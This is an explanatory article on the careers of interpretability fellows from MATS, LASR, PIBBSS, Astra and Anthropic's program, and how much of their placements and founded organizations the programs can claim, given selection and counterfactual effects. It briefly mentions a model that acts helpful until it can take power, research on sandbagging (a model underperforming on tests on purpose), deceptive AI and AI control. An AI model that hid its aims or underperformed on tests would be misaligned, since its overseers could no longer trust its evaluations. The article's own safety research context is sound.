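# Where interpretability fellows went, and how much of it their programs can claim

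## The fellowships, their interpretability fellows and the question of credit

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. Its mentored research fellowships are short paid programs in which an established researcher supervises newcomers on a research project. The largest is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, formerly SERI MATS), which took its first participants in late 2021. Many fellows, at MATS and at smaller programs, have worked on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. Some now do that work at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, two of the companies that build the most capable models, or at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests such models. Others have founded organizations. The programs cite these careers as signs of their success, but they may not deserve all the credit, because they choose fellows from a large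 pool of applicants and some of those fellows were already heading for such careers.

A neural network consists of very many numerical weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the network does its task well. Nobody writes the resulting algorithm or can simply read it off the weights. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover it by studying the weights and the intermediate values the network computes on particular inputs (its activations). Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team and mentors at MATS, says in MATS's *AI Interpretability* that this matters for safety because a model that is helpful and a model that acts helpful until it can take power may look the same from the outside. One common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to re-express activations as a long list of "features", only a few of them active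 at a time. Researchers hope that each feature matches a recognizable concept.

### What a fellow receives and how a cohort runs

A fellowship gives newcomers several things they would otherwise have to find separately. For the cohort that starts in January 2027, MATS offers a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 of compute (time on the chips that train and run models), housing, food and travel. The main program lasts 12 weeks, in offices in Berkeley and London. Each fellow has a mentor and a research manager, a staff member who helps scope the project and keep it moving.

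In *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, a report by MATS staff on the program's fifth cohort, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues found that the median fellow's mentor spent only two hours a week communicating with them. Of the fellows surveyed, 38% called mentorship the most valuable part of the program, and half of the rest named their peers. Because MATS chose those peers, it is hard to separate what the program does for a fellow from whom it admits, even before looking at careers.

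Admission runs from late summer to November. Applicants fill in a general form, name two references and take a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who advance on the empirical track, which covers hands-on experiments with models and includes interpretability, take one or two standardized assessments of research taste and technical skill. The coding assessment alone takes three to five hours. The remaining applicants then apply to particular streams, which are groups of fellows under one mentor or mentor team. Mentors read the applications, often hold interviews or set work tests, and rank the people they want. MATS combines their rankings with the applicants' own to decide who gets an offer.

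Some mentors have added their own filters. For the winter of 2023–24, Nanda took 30 people into an online training phase, with three weeks of lectures, paper discussions and pair programming followed by a two-week research sprint. Nanda then chose ten of them for the main program, based mostly on their work in the sprint.

The main phase of that cohort ran for ten weeks in Berkeley. Halfway through, every fellow had to submit a research plan explaining what risk the project addressed and how the work might reduce it. The phase ended with a two-day symposium of ten-minute talks. Fifty fellows then applied for an extension, a further funded period with lighter supervision, and MATS accepted 36 of them. It considered mentors' endorsements, the grades on the research plans, and whether the fellow had secured money from an outside funder. Extensions now last 6 to 12 months, and MATS puts the acceptance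 rate above 80%. One fellow may therefore spend three months in the program and another fifteen, a difference to keep in mind when a program reports what its "fellows" went on to do.

The fifth MATS cohort had 63 fellows, chosen from 429 applicants, at a time when MATS estimated that the whole field had about 500 technical researchers. That one cohort was about an eighth the size of the field. By September 2026, MATS counted 631 participants since late 2021.

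### The other programs

LASR Labs, in London, puts its fellows into teams of three or four for 13 weeks, pays them £15,000 each and expects every team to finish a paper. Its listed topics include mechanistic interpretability. One LASR paper, *A is for Absorption*, examined a flaw in sparse autoencoders. Joseph Bloom, a former MATS fellow, mentored the team.

PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) offers fellowships of about three months, mostly to people who have a doctorate or are well on the way to one, in fields such as neuroscience, mathematics and philosophy. It has run since 2022 and reports over 73 alumni. The 2024 cohort's subjects included machine consciousness and cultural evolution, but PIBBSS also describes straightforward interpretability work. Matthew Clarke found that the features in sparse autoencoders do not occur independently, although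 a simple picture of them would suggest that they do. Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor of mathematics at Toronto, worked on the theory behind developmental interpretability, which studies how a network's internal structure forms during training.

Anthropic started its own fellows program in early 2025. Fellows work with mentors from the company for four months, and Anthropic reports more than 200 fellows so far. The stipend was $3,850 a week for the cohorts that began in May and July 2026. Fellows have built and released open-source tools for drawing attribution graphs, diagrams that partly trace the internal steps a language model takes to produce an output.

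Redwood Research, an AI safety organization in Berkeley, ran an early month-long residency called REMIX. The residency was entirely about the internals of models, so its participants clearly count as interpretability fellows. Constellation, a Berkeley research center that helped run REMIX, then opened the Astra Fellowship in the winter of 2023–24, with room for about 20 people.

It is unclear whether Astra counts as an interpretability fellowship. The current round lasts six months and pays $8,400 a month. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* lists its core subjects as alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend), control (limiting the damage a model could do if it did not), evaluations and scalable oversight, and does not mention interpretability. Some Astra fellows may well have worked on interpretability, but an Astra fellowship alone is not evidence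 that a given fellow did. By contrast, *Fellowship Fall 25* from Goodfire, a company that specializes in interpretability, requires every fellow to do an interpretability project.

### Who counts as an interpretability fellow

MATS has no official category for interpretability fellows. It sorts applicants into seven tracks (Empirical, Theory, Strategy & Forecasting, Policy & Governance, Systems Security, Founding & Field-Building, and Biosecurity), and the Empirical track covers interpretability along with control, evaluations and several other subjects. Anyone counting interpretability fellows therefore has to choose whether to classify them by mentor, by project, or by what they published from the fellowship. Some of the best-known alumni count under one of these tests but not another.

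Marius Hobbhahn, who now runs the London safety organization Apollo Research, took part in the winter of 2022–23. His mentor was Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher now at Anthropic, whose stream that winter was about deceptive AI, but Hobbhahn also published several pieces on mechanistic interpretability. Counting fellows by publications would include him, though counting them by mentor probably would not. Jesse Hoogland was in the same stream and became interested there in how networks develop during training. He later helped organize conferences that led to the developmental interpretability research agenda. He is even harder to classify, because he did most of his interpretability work after the stream ended.

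Nina Panickssery was another of Hubinger's fellows, in the summer of 2023. Her paper *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* presents a way to change a model's behavior by adding a vector to its activations. One could call that interpretability or a neighboring technique, though MATS later listed her among its interpretability mentors. Bloom is clearly an interpretability fellow. Nanda mentored him in the fifth cohort, and he wrote SAE Lens, a software package for sparse autoencoders.

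Classifying fellows by mentor has also become less reliable, even in the clearest stream, Nanda's. He now describes his approach as pragmatic, and it includes methods such as reading and editing a model's written reasoning, which don't require examining the model's internals. A fellow in his stream could spend the whole program on such work. According to *Neel Nanda*, MATS's page for his current stream, he has worked with about 60 fellows, so how this stream is counted could noticeably change a total.

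The same uncertainty shows up in the figures for a single cohort. Rocket and colleagues report that 52% of the presentations at the end of the Winter 2023–24 program featured interpretability research, and that 37% featured mechanistic interpretability. In the discussion below the report, Ryan Kidd, who co-wrote it, put the share of fellows working on interpretability at 44%, which would be about 28 of the 63. These numbers are compatible. The 37% excludes other kinds of interpretability, and the share of talks can differ from the share of fellows, for instance because Nanda's fellows worked in pairs. But a writer could make interpretability look dominant in this ten-week program by quoting 52%, or like a minority interest by quoting 37%.

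None of the three can be extrapolated to all 631 participants. MATS thought the share of interpretability in that cohort was too high and said it would reduce it in favor of evaluations, oversight and control. It has since added tracks, such as biosecurity, that have little to do with interpretability.

Most published outcome figures do not separate interpretability fellows from the rest. MATS reports that 75% of its alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security, but that figure covers fellows in every subject, as do the 90% that LASR Labs reports and the figure of over 80% that Constellation gives for Astra's first cohort. Applying these figures to interpretability fellows means assuming that they fare about as well as everyone else. They may do better, since Anthropic and Google DeepMind both have strong interpretability teams that a fellow could hope to join, or worse, if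 the subject's popularity means that more people are trained than those teams can hire.

### What it would mean for a program to deserve the credit

Ines, an invented fellow, finishes a physics degree, gets into a fellowship and writes a paper on sparse autoencoders with her mentor. Nine months after the program ends, she joins the interpretability team of an AI company. The program counts her in its placement rate, the share of its alumni who hold a given kind of job at a given date. The program's effect on her depends on her counterfactual, which is what would have happened to her if it had not accepted her.

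Without the program, she might have become a software engineer and never entered the field. The program's effect is the difference between what she did and what she would have done otherwise, which in that case is her whole career in interpretability.

Perhaps the fellow would have taught herself from public materials, applied around, and joined the same team a year later. In that case, the program got her there a year sooner, an effect called acceleration. A year can be worth a lot to someone who thinks the next few years of AI development are the ones that matter. But the program added only one year of work, and it would overstate its effect many times over if it claimed her whole career.

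Or perhaps the company would have hired her on the same date anyway, because it was looking for the same abilities that got her into the fellowship. The program effect on her job is then zero, though she may have learned something or made friends she would not otherwise have met. If a program admits many people like this, its alumni will do better than the average applicant even if it teaches them nothing. The advantage they would have had anyway, because the program admitted stronger or keener people, is a selection effect.

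All three versions of Ines count equally toward the placement rate. A program with 80% of its alumni in the field might have caused nearly all of them to enter it, helped most of them enter some months sooner, or been very good at selecting people who would have entered without help. Real cohorts are surely a mixture, and the disagreement is over the proportions.

At the start of the Winter 2023–24 program, MATS asked its fellows how they would most likely have spent the winter if MATS did not exist, and let them give more than one answer. Independent alignment research without a mentor drew 24%, a job at a technology company outside alignment 21%, alignment research with a mentor 13%, and taking classes 13%. So a fair number expected to be doing research in the field anyway, with less support. But the answers cover a single winter, and Ines's case depends on what would have happened over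 years. A fellow who would have taken classes that winter might have got the same job a year later, and one who would have researched alone might have run out of money by the summer and left.

Without MATS, one respondent would have gone to the Astra Fellowship or, if that had not existed either, back to a PhD. For this person, the effect of MATS alone is only the difference between two rather similar fellowships, but the effect of having any fellowships at all could be much larger.

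## Moves to Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute

Neel Nanda has given the fullest first-hand count of where interpretability fellows went. In August 2025, while recruiting for his next MATS stream, he wrote that he had mentored 50 junior researchers in three years. Seven were doing interpretability research at frontier AI labs, and two alumni led research teams at the UK AI Security Institute. The host of the 80,000 Hours podcast also cited about 50 mentees and seven at frontier labs when he interviewed Nanda that year, but he probably got those figures from Nanda.

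The count of destinations is now more than a year old. MATS currently credits Nanda with about 60 fellows in one place on his stream's page and "about 50 alumni" in another, without saying where any of them work. The larger figure may include fellows still in the program, or one figure may be older than the other.

Nanda named only one of the seven, Arthur Conmy. For most other moves, the best evidence is MATS's published alumni profiles. MATS naturally picks people who did well, so the profiles show the routes people take but are poor evidence of how many take them.

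### Google DeepMind

According to his own page, Conmy studied mathematics at Cambridge until 2022, worked at Redwood Research in 2022 and 2023, and already had an interpretability paper when he joined MATS as a fellow in 2023. He became a research engineer on Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team the same year. Also in 2023, he and four co-authors published a method for automatically finding circuits, the parts of a network that together carry out a particular task. NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, selected the paper as a spotlight.

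By August 2025 he was leading the company's applied interpretability team and reporting to Nanda. An older MATS profile describes him as one of the core engineers who first added probes to deployed versions of Gemini, Google's main family of models. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, for example to detect misuse.

Conmy seems to have left Google DeepMind since then. MATS's *Arthur Conmy* lists him at Anthropic, with Google DeepMind as a former employer. It gives no date for the move, which presumably came after June 2026, when he last updated the list of papers on his own page. That page still gives Google DeepMind as his employer. On it, he describes his work there as post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves, and says he previously worked on mechanistic interpretability.

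### The UK AI Security Institute

Joseph Bloom took longer to reach his present job. He was in Nanda's stream in the winter of 2023–24, and in 2024 he co-wrote a workshop paper with Nanda, Conmy and two others. The paper used sparse autoencoders to interpret the outputs of attention layers, the parts of a language model that carry information from one word to another. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., January 2025) lists him as a co-author from Decode Research, a safety-focused organization.

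MATS now lists him as Head of Model Transparency at the Institute. He works on interpretability, how well people can monitor models, and the risk of losing control of them. His team recently published research on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test.

MATS does not say when Bloom started at the Institute. Nanda did not name the two team leaders he counted in August 2025, but if Bloom was one of them, he moved there between January and August of that year, roughly a year to a year and a half after the main phase of his fellowship. In between, he worked elsewhere, released software and mentored the LASR team that wrote *A is for Absorption*. The Institute had plenty of public work to judge him by, and it is hard to say how much of that work he would have produced without MATS.

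Jay Bailey, another MATS alumnus, also used to work at the Institute. He has experience evaluating frontier models, and MATS now lists him at Arcadia Impact. Whether a count of MATS alumni at the Institute includes him depends on the year.

### Anthropic

Wes Gurnee is the clearest case of an interpretability fellow who joined Anthropic's interpretability team. According to MATS's *Wes Gurnee*, he worked under Nanda in the winter of 2022–23 on superposition, the idea that a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. This makes single neurons hard to interpret, and Gurnee worked on methods for separating the concepts. He then finished a PhD at MIT, partly in collaboration with fellows from later MATS cohorts, before joining Anthropic. He now develops methods for extracting circuits from frontier models and studies models' high-level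 properties, which Nanda calls "model biology".

The other Anthropic employees that MATS has profiled mostly do different kinds of safety research. Johannes Treutlein took part in summer 2022 under Evan Hubinger, with whom he co-wrote *Conditioning Predictive Models*, a paper on strategies for using predictive AI models safely. He then started a PhD at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. Since 2024 he has worked at Anthropic on alignment stress-testing, which means looking for ways that safety techniques fail. Neither his fellowship paper nor his job is in interpretability, so he does not count as an interpretability fellow by any of the usual tests.

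Sam Marks is harder to classify. His MATS profile lists him in the same summer 2022 cohort, which had 31 fellows, but does not link his fellowship to interpretability. He then worked on interpretability as a postdoc under David Bau of Northeastern University. He now leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, which is separate from the interpretability team and works on honesty, auditing models for misalignment and better oversight. Dan Valentine, also at Anthropic, works on scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise models whose work people cannot easily check.

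Nina Panickssery joined Anthropic as a research scientist after her summer 2023 fellowship under Hubinger. Her paper on steering Llama 2 won an Outstanding Paper Award at ACL 2024, a leading conference on language processing. MATS gives her job title but not her team, and describes the fellows she has since mentored as working on alignment projects, so we can't count her as a member of the interpretability team without more information.

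At least five MATS alumni, or six counting Conmy, have gone to work at Anthropic, but that total is a poor measure of interpretability training. Gurnee is the only one whose profile places both his fellowship and his job in interpretability. Conmy may be a second, since MATS lists interpretability among his mentoring subjects, but it does not name his team.

### When the mentor is also the employer

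Conmy later worked for his former mentor, and Panickssery joined the company where her mentor already worked. Such hires make sense for employers because a fellowship gives them information about a candidate that is otherwise hard to get.

Employers normally judge researchers by a CV, some hours of interviews and perhaps a test. They can assess coding ability reasonably well this way, but are much worse at assessing what Nanda calls research taste, which includes choosing a good problem, designing an experiment that could settle it and knowing when to abandon a dead end. Nanda thinks these skills take a long time to learn because the feedback is poor. For the same reason, it takes a long time to see whether somebody has them.

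Nanda can watch people use these skills before he decides whether to hire them. For the round that began in the autumn of 2025, he asked applicants to spend 12 to 20 hours on an interpretability problem of their choice and send him a write-up. About 32 were to go through his online phase and research sprint, and about eight of those would continue to 12 weeks in person. He meets each pair for an hour and a half a week during the in-person phase while they write a paper, about 18 hours in total. If fellows stay for an extension, he can observe their work for several more months.

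If one of these fellows later applies to his team, Nanda already knows far more about them than an interviewer could find out in a day. The fellow may still have to interview, but the hiring decision is much less risky. The fellow also knows what it is like to work for him. Because MATS, a charity, pays the stipend, the company gets something like a long work trial while providing little more than its researcher's time.

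This could be a real program effect even for a fellow who learned nothing. Suppose Ines, the invented fellow, is already good enough for the team but has no papers or contacts to get her noticed. After three months in the stream, the right person knows how good she is, and she gets a job she would otherwise have missed. Conmy probably gained less in this way, since he already had published work.

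But a mentor hiring his own fellow is weaker evidence that the fellowship made that person a better researcher. Nanda chooses the fellows, supervises them and may then employ them. If he thinks highly of someone after the sprint, he will probably admit them, and he may well want them on his team a year later for the same reasons, so the hire partly reflects his judgment at admission. Bloom's job is a more independent sign of ability, because the Institute had not picked him for MATS.

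Mentors can also help fellows get jobs elsewhere. In a MATS alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025, 21 of 123 respondents named a reference from their mentor as one of the ways the program had helped them. Former fellows also become mentors and look for new people themselves. Conmy, a researcher at Anthropic, has his own MATS stream and, according to MATS, interviews participants in Nanda's sprint whom Nanda cannot take.

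Rocket and colleagues reported that mentors thought 41% of the 56 winter 2023–24 fellows they evaluated, or about 23 people, could get a job offer from an AI lab's safety team. Many of that cohort went on to an extension in the spring. The *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that most fellows in the extension were aiming for a frontier lab, but that MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join one and succeeded.

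Both findings can be right. A fellow may be good enough for a team that has no opening, and Gurnee and Treutlein both spent time in graduate school before they joined Anthropic. But if the mentors judged 23 people correctly, being good enough did not guarantee a job soon after the program. That is a reason to doubt that months of supervised work lead to one as reliably as Conmy's case might suggest.

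### The Anthropic Fellows Program

Anthropic runs its own fellowship and recruits from it directly. In a job posting for the fellowship, it asks for applicants interested in a full-time role and says it does not guarantee offers, though strong performance may show that a fellow would be a good fit. MATS fellows, by contrast, are paid by one organization and might be hired by another.

Anthropic reports that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts later joined the company full-time to work on AI safety. In the job posting, the company says that over 40% of fellows in previous cohorts received a full-time offer. Some fellows presumably declined their offers, but the two figures may cover different cohorts, so the difference between them is not a good estimate of how many did.

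Anthropic does not say how many fellows either percentage is based on. It initially planned a pilot of 10 to 15 people, and 35% of that is about four or five. It now counts more than 200 fellows, and 35% of 200 is 70. But that total probably includes people who have not finished yet, while the conversion rate covers only past cohorts. The rate could therefore represent a handful of hires or several dozen, and a handful would be much weaker evidence of how later cohorts will fare.

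Like most of the programs' outcome figures, the rate covers fellows in every subject. The subjects Anthropic named for the pilot were adversarial robustness (how well a model withstands inputs designed to make it fail), evaluations of dangerous capabilities and scalable oversight. Neither percentage shows how many interpretability fellows the company hired, or for which team.

Anthropic's 35% and Nanda's 14% (seven out of 50) measure different outcomes for different groups of people. Anthropic's figure covers any kind of safety work at the company, which asked in advance for people who might want to join it. Nanda's covers only interpretability work, though at any frontier lab, and his stream takes people who may not want such a job, such as professors. The two rates would differ even if both programs helped their fellows equally.

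Direct recruitment also makes it harder to tell how much credit a program deserves. Anthropic presumably looks for much the same qualities in fellows as in employees, so if it hires a large share of its fellows, that is probably partly because it had already selected them for those qualities.

Fellows whom Anthropic does not hire may still benefit from the program, because other employers can read their papers. In a posting for the cohorts from July 2026 onward, reprinted by a job board, Anthropic says that fellows mainly use open-source models and public interfaces and aim for a public result such as a paper. Over 80% of fellows in one earlier cohort produced papers. It would be much harder for other employers to see the fellows' work if they had spent their time on Anthropic's internal systems.

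### What seven out of fifty can show

Nanda's count of seven covers only people who do one kind of research at one kind of employer. It excludes Bloom because he works for a government, and it would probably exclude a former fellow with a job like Marks's. Adding the two team leaders at the Institute brings the count to nine, or 18%, and other alumni may work there without leading a team.

The bigger problem is that some of the 50 had much more time than others to find a job. Nanda's eight fellows from the summer of 2025 were still in the program, or had barely finished it, when he published his count. If the 50 include them, leaving them out gives seven out of 42, or 17%.

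One can go a little further with Nanda's list of the backgrounds of his fellows in the four most recent cohorts. It adds up to 33 people, which leaves about 17 from earlier on. If all seven lab researchers came from those 17, the early cohorts sent 41% of their members to frontier labs to do interpretability. If some of the seven were more recent fellows, the early share was lower. The count therefore fits a stream that sends about one fellow in seven to such a job. It fits equally well with one that sends about two in five, given enough time. (All of this assumes that the 50 junior researchers were MATS fellows, which Nanda's wording leaves open.)

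Many of the recent fellows also had degrees to finish. Up to 20 of the 33 were current or recent students when they arrived: seven undergraduates, three master's students, one physics PhD student and nine people who were doing a machine learning PhD or had recently completed one. Gurnee was a PhD student too, and a count right after his fellowship would have put him in the same category as someone who had given up on the field, because neither was working at a frontier lab.

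The percentage can also fall because new people join, even if nobody changes jobs. Ha (2025), in *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!*, announced about eight more places for June to August 2026, and Nanda had planned for a similar number from January to March. If seven people were still at frontier labs, they would make up 12% of the current total of about 60.

The seven themselves have probably changed as well. Conmy says he was no longer mainly an interpretability researcher by mid-2026, though he was still at Google DeepMind. A strict count would have excluded him then, but might include him again after his move to Anthropic. With so few people, one such change moves the share by two percentage points.

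Seven would be a small number from which to predict how future fellows will do, even if all 50 had finished years ago. If each fellow had the same independent chance of ending up in such a job, a standard 95% confidence interval for that chance would be about 7% to 26%. The uncertainty is greater than this range suggests, because some fellows arrived with several interpretability papers and others with almost no experience of the subject.

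The frontier-lab figures in MATS's analysis of its 2025 alumni survey are not usable, so they can't make up for the small numbers. They range from 50% to 100% depending on the cohort. For the 18 respondents from the extension of the summer 2025 cohort, MATS reports 100% at frontier labs and 94% at AI safety organizations. These people had only just finished the main program, so it is very unlikely that all of them already had jobs at frontier labs. The column almost certainly contains a coding error. The survey was also voluntary, and MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer.

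A more useful figure would be the share of each cohort doing interpretability research two years after the fellowship, with people still in PhDs listed separately. Calculating this for Nanda's stream would mean looking up about 50 people, most of whom he presumably still knows.

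## New organizations, start-ups and PhD programs

Some interpretability fellows founded organizations instead of joining an existing team. A founder can create jobs for a dozen other researchers, so a program could achieve more by causing one good organization to exist than by placing several people at a lab. But founders are often people who would have done something notable anyway, and the evidence that a program made the difference comes mostly from the founders themselves.

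### Apollo Research

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, was in MATS's winter 2022–23 cohort. According to MATS's *Marius Hobbhahn*, the cohort had 58 fellows and 17 mentors and ran for six weeks online, then two months in Berkeley. Hobbhahn (2023) introduced Apollo on May 30, 2023, in *Announcing Apollo Research*, and named eight starting members: himself, Lee Sharkey, Beren Millidge (who has since left), Chris Akin, Lucius Bushnaq, Dan Braun, Mikita Balesni and Jérémy Scheurer. Their research plan was split evenly between interpretability, including work on superposition, and testing models' behavior for signs of deception.

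In a 2024 MATS survey, Hobbhahn said that Apollo "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". In a testimonial for MATS, he said this was "almost certainly" the case. He explained that founders need to know and trust each other, and that it is hard to find people who have similar research plans and are also pleasant to work with. He said MATS let many of Apollo's founders get to know each other and watch each other's research progress before committing to anything.

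This explanation is plausible. In the same survey, 63% of the 72 respondents said they had met a research collaborator through MATS. Hobbhahn is also well placed to know how he met his colleagues, though less so to know what he would have done if he had never gone to Berkeley. His two statements amount to one piece of evidence, since they come from the same person and MATS published both.

Hobbhahn does not say which founders he means. Balesni was also a MATS fellow, under the researcher Owain Evans, and Sharkey has been a MATS mentor. It would help to know how many of the other five had any connection with MATS, and when each first worked with Hobbhahn.

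Some of them had other chances to meet. When Hobbhahn announced Apollo, he wrote that many of the team had worked together before, but he did not say where. He had taken part in the 2021–22 AI Safety Camp, a cheap, part-time online program in which teams of newcomers do research. Bushnaq took part in the spring of 2022 and says that, for him, MATS could not have replaced it. The two may have met there, but they may equally have worked on separate projects and never spoken.

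Hobbhahn wrote that the camp influenced his decision to go deeper into AI safety but had less impact on him than MATS did. He wrote this while arguing that funders should keep the camp going, so he had no obvious reason to flatter MATS. That makes his comparison somewhat more persuasive than a testimonial on MATS's own site.

Hobbhahn was also a strong candidate before he arrived. His CV lists a machine learning PhD that he began in 2020, several publications, part-time research for Epoch (a group that studies trends in AI), and a scheme he founded to connect talented people with senior AI experts. With this record, he might well have started an organization without any fellowship. His claim could still be true, because he credits MATS with bringing the founders together, not with making him able to lead them.

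That claim depends on what "Apollo" means. Without MATS, this group of eight might never have formed, and Hobbhahn might have founded a similar organization with other people. In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, written a few months after the launch, he argued that the field had a lot of unused talent which existing organizations were too slow to absorb, though he admitted that he was biased as a founder. If he was right, there were other capable people he could have worked with. But without MATS, he might not have trusted any of them enough to start an organization together.

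Other backers can also claim some credit for Apollo. In July 2022, Hobbhahn received a grant of $30,103 for nine months of independent safety research alongside his PhD, and the funder's page, *Marius Hobbhahn*, lists the founding of Apollo among the outcomes. At its launch, Apollo had some starter funding but estimated it was $1.4 million short for its first year. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, has recommended a grant of $2,178,700 for general support. Apollo may have needed this money as much as it needed MATS. If so, Apollo would not exist if any one of these backers had been missing, and none of them can take credit for the whole organization.

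### Timaeus and the value of a year

Jesse Hoogland, who was in the same stream as Hobbhahn, is more cautious. He is now executive director of Timaeus, which works on developmental interpretability. Its research draws on singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of learning suited to models such as neural networks, in which many different weight settings can produce the same behavior.

Timaeus's entry in the 2024 survey lists the organization's founding as the outcome and MATS's influence as "very hard to say". It adds that something like Timaeus's research agenda would probably have existed anyway, but "we probably accelerated it by more than a year". The "we" seems to mean Timaeus's founders. If so, the estimate is of their effect on the agenda, and MATS's own effect depends on how much it helped them accelerate it.

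Hobbhahn makes a claim of existence and Hoogland a claim of acceleration, and the difference between them grows with time. Apollo is now about 41 months old. If nothing like it would have existed without MATS, MATS can claim a share in all 41 months of its work and in all its future work. If the same people would have started it a year later, MATS brought the work forward by 12 months, however old Apollo gets. Treating a claim of acceleration as a claim of existence would therefore already overstate MATS's effect on Apollo more than threefold.

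The two claims also need different evidence. For Apollo, the relevant evidence would be the founders' earliest joint papers, grant applications and messages. If several of them were already making joint plans in the autumn of 2022, MATS did not bring them together. If they first met in Berkeley, the claim is much stronger, though they might otherwise have met elsewhere. Kidd, who co-directs MATS, has suggested that programs like his should be compared with a world in which junior researchers apply for funding, move to a research hub and hope a mentor answers their emails. Hobbhahn already had funding and publications, so he could have done that more easily than most. He might have found his co-founders in a shared office in London, though perhaps not within a few months.

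For Timaeus, what other researchers were doing matters more than the founders' history. If people with no connection to Hoogland were already using singular learning theory to study how networks develop, the agenda would probably have appeared without him. If nobody was, he may have been too modest. This is hard to check afterwards, because once Timaeus had published its ideas, others could build on them and had little reason to work them out separately.

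Another survey answer concerns two conferences on singular learning theory and alignment, which Hoogland had helped to organize. The respondent ticked "probably no version of this would have happened otherwise", but also ticked boxes for a speed-up of less than six months and of more than six months, perhaps because the answers refer to different conferences. The answer is compatible with Hoogland's caution about the agenda that grew out of such conferences, since other people could have reached similar ideas without attending one.

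A founder of Cadenza Labs, an alignment organization, also answered, saying that probably no version of it would have happened without MATS. The founder of PRISM Eval, which built an automated system for finding ways to make models misbehave, ticked boxes saying that MATS had sped up the outcome by more than six months, that it had made the outcome much better, and that possibly no version would have happened without it. The first and last answers conflict, because speeding up an outcome implies that it would have happened later anyway. Answers like this are better read as a sign of the founder's uncertainty than as an estimate of the program's effect.

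### Leap Labs, Decode Research and the 10% figure

In a 2025 call for applications, MATS wrote that 10% of alumni who graduated before 2025 had "co-founded active AI safety/security start-ups". Its examples were Apollo, Atla AI, Timaeus, Leap Labs, Theorem Labs and Workshop Labs.

MATS did not define "start-up", and it has worded the claim differently elsewhere. In a fundraising appeal, MATS said 10% of the same alumni "founded AI safety orgs or teams". That could include someone who set up a team inside a company or government institute, and it no longer requires the organization to be active. In its call for summer 2026, MATS applied the figure of about 10% to its alumni in general, including recent graduates, and added Simplex to the examples.

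The number of founders depends on the wording. The 72 people who answered the 2024 survey were 46% of the alumni of the first four programs, which implies about 157 alumni. The fifth cohort had 63 fellows and the sixth, according to MATS's *Joseph Bloom*, had about 90. That makes about 310 people before 2025, or slightly fewer because some took part twice, and 10% of them is about 31 founders. By the time of the summer 2026 call, MATS counted 446 fellows, and 10% of those would be about 45. Both versions can be accurate only if about fourteen more people had founded something in the meantime or the figures were rounded generously.

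The 31 founders may have started closer to 15 organizations, because two alumni who start a company together count twice. MATS has named seven organizations across the two calls for applications. Of these, Apollo and Timaeus are the best documented as interpretability organizations with an alumnus among the founders, though interpretability was only ever part of Apollo's work.

Leap Labs is probably a third such organization. MATS does not name the alumnus who founded it, but it was probably Jessica Rumbelow, who was at Leap when she contributed to the January 2025 survey of open problems in interpretability by Sharkey and colleagues. Unlike Hobbhahn and Hoogland, she has not publicly estimated what would have happened without MATS.

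Decode Research, which builds interpretability tools, also has a MATS co-founder, most likely Joseph Bloom, who was working there by January 2025. The *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* lists the founding as an outcome of that spring's extension, while MATS's page on the summer 2024 cohort lists it as an outcome of the summer, so adding up organizations by cohort would count Decode twice. The spring is the better fit because Bloom was a fellow in the winter before both.

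Even a carefully defined 10% would not show how many of these people would have founded something anyway. *AI safety undervalues founders* responds to the objection that great founders don't need help because they "make things happen regardless". It accepts that many succeed without an incubator or generous starting capital, but points out that Y Combinator, the best-known program for technology start-ups, has produced some great ones. However, Y Combinator also chooses its founders from many applicants, so, as with MATS, those who succeeded might have done so without the program.

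Hobbhahn's argument about trust is a better reply to the objection. Even a very determined founder needs colleagues, and an admissions committee cannot select for a partnership that does not exist yet. If MATS admits two people who have never met and they start an organization a few months after the program, MATS probably brought them together, even though their abilities came from elsewhere. MATS could ask each of the 31 or so founders whether they met a co-founder in the program. The share who did would be better evidence of its effect than the 10% figure.

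### Goodfire and second moves

Most fellows who go into industry join an existing organization. Goodfire is an obvious choice for interpretability researchers. MATS lists it among the organizations that have hired its alumni, but doesn't say which alumni or how many.

The best-documented move from the MATS circle to Goodfire is that of Lee Sharkey, a mentor. In January 2025, he was still at Apollo, as were Bushnaq and several others who co-wrote the paper on open problems. About a year later, the host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution referred to him as "Lee Sharkey of Goodfire" in an interview with Kidd, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*.

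It is less clear whether the rest of Apollo's interpretability group went with Sharkey. According to an Apollo Research hiring notice, Bushnaq and Braun were leading that work in August 2023, with advice from Sharkey. Bushnaq's profile on a discussion forum lists him at Apollo, but people often forget to update such profiles, as Conmy's page shows. So only Sharkey's move is safe to count.

His move affects how to judge what MATS achieved through Apollo. In 2023, one could fairly have described Apollo as a new interpretability group that MATS had helped create. By 2026, the person who had guided its interpretability research was working at Goodfire. The research probably continued, but a count of interpretability researchers at organizations founded by alumni would now exclude him. MATS also has a weaker claim on his work at Goodfire than at Apollo, since he was already experienced enough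 to advise others when Apollo began.

Bloom's career shows the same problem for a fellow. A count at the start of 2025 would have recorded him at a small organization that he had probably co-founded, while a count today would record him as a team leader at the UK AI Security Institute. Each count would be right, but neither would show that he had held both positions. He may also appear in two of MATS's claims, as one of the 10% who founded something and as one of the alumni whom the Institute hired. Both claims can include him, but adding them together could count him twice.

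Founders outside interpretability also move on. Quentin Feuillade-Montixi co-founded PRISM Eval after MATS and, according to MATS, is now founding another company, WeaveMind. He could still be counted as the co-founder of an active AI safety start-up if PRISM Eval is operating, even though he no longer seems to work there. A table with each alumnus's job after six months, two years and four years would avoid most of these problems.

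### Starting, resuming and pausing a PhD

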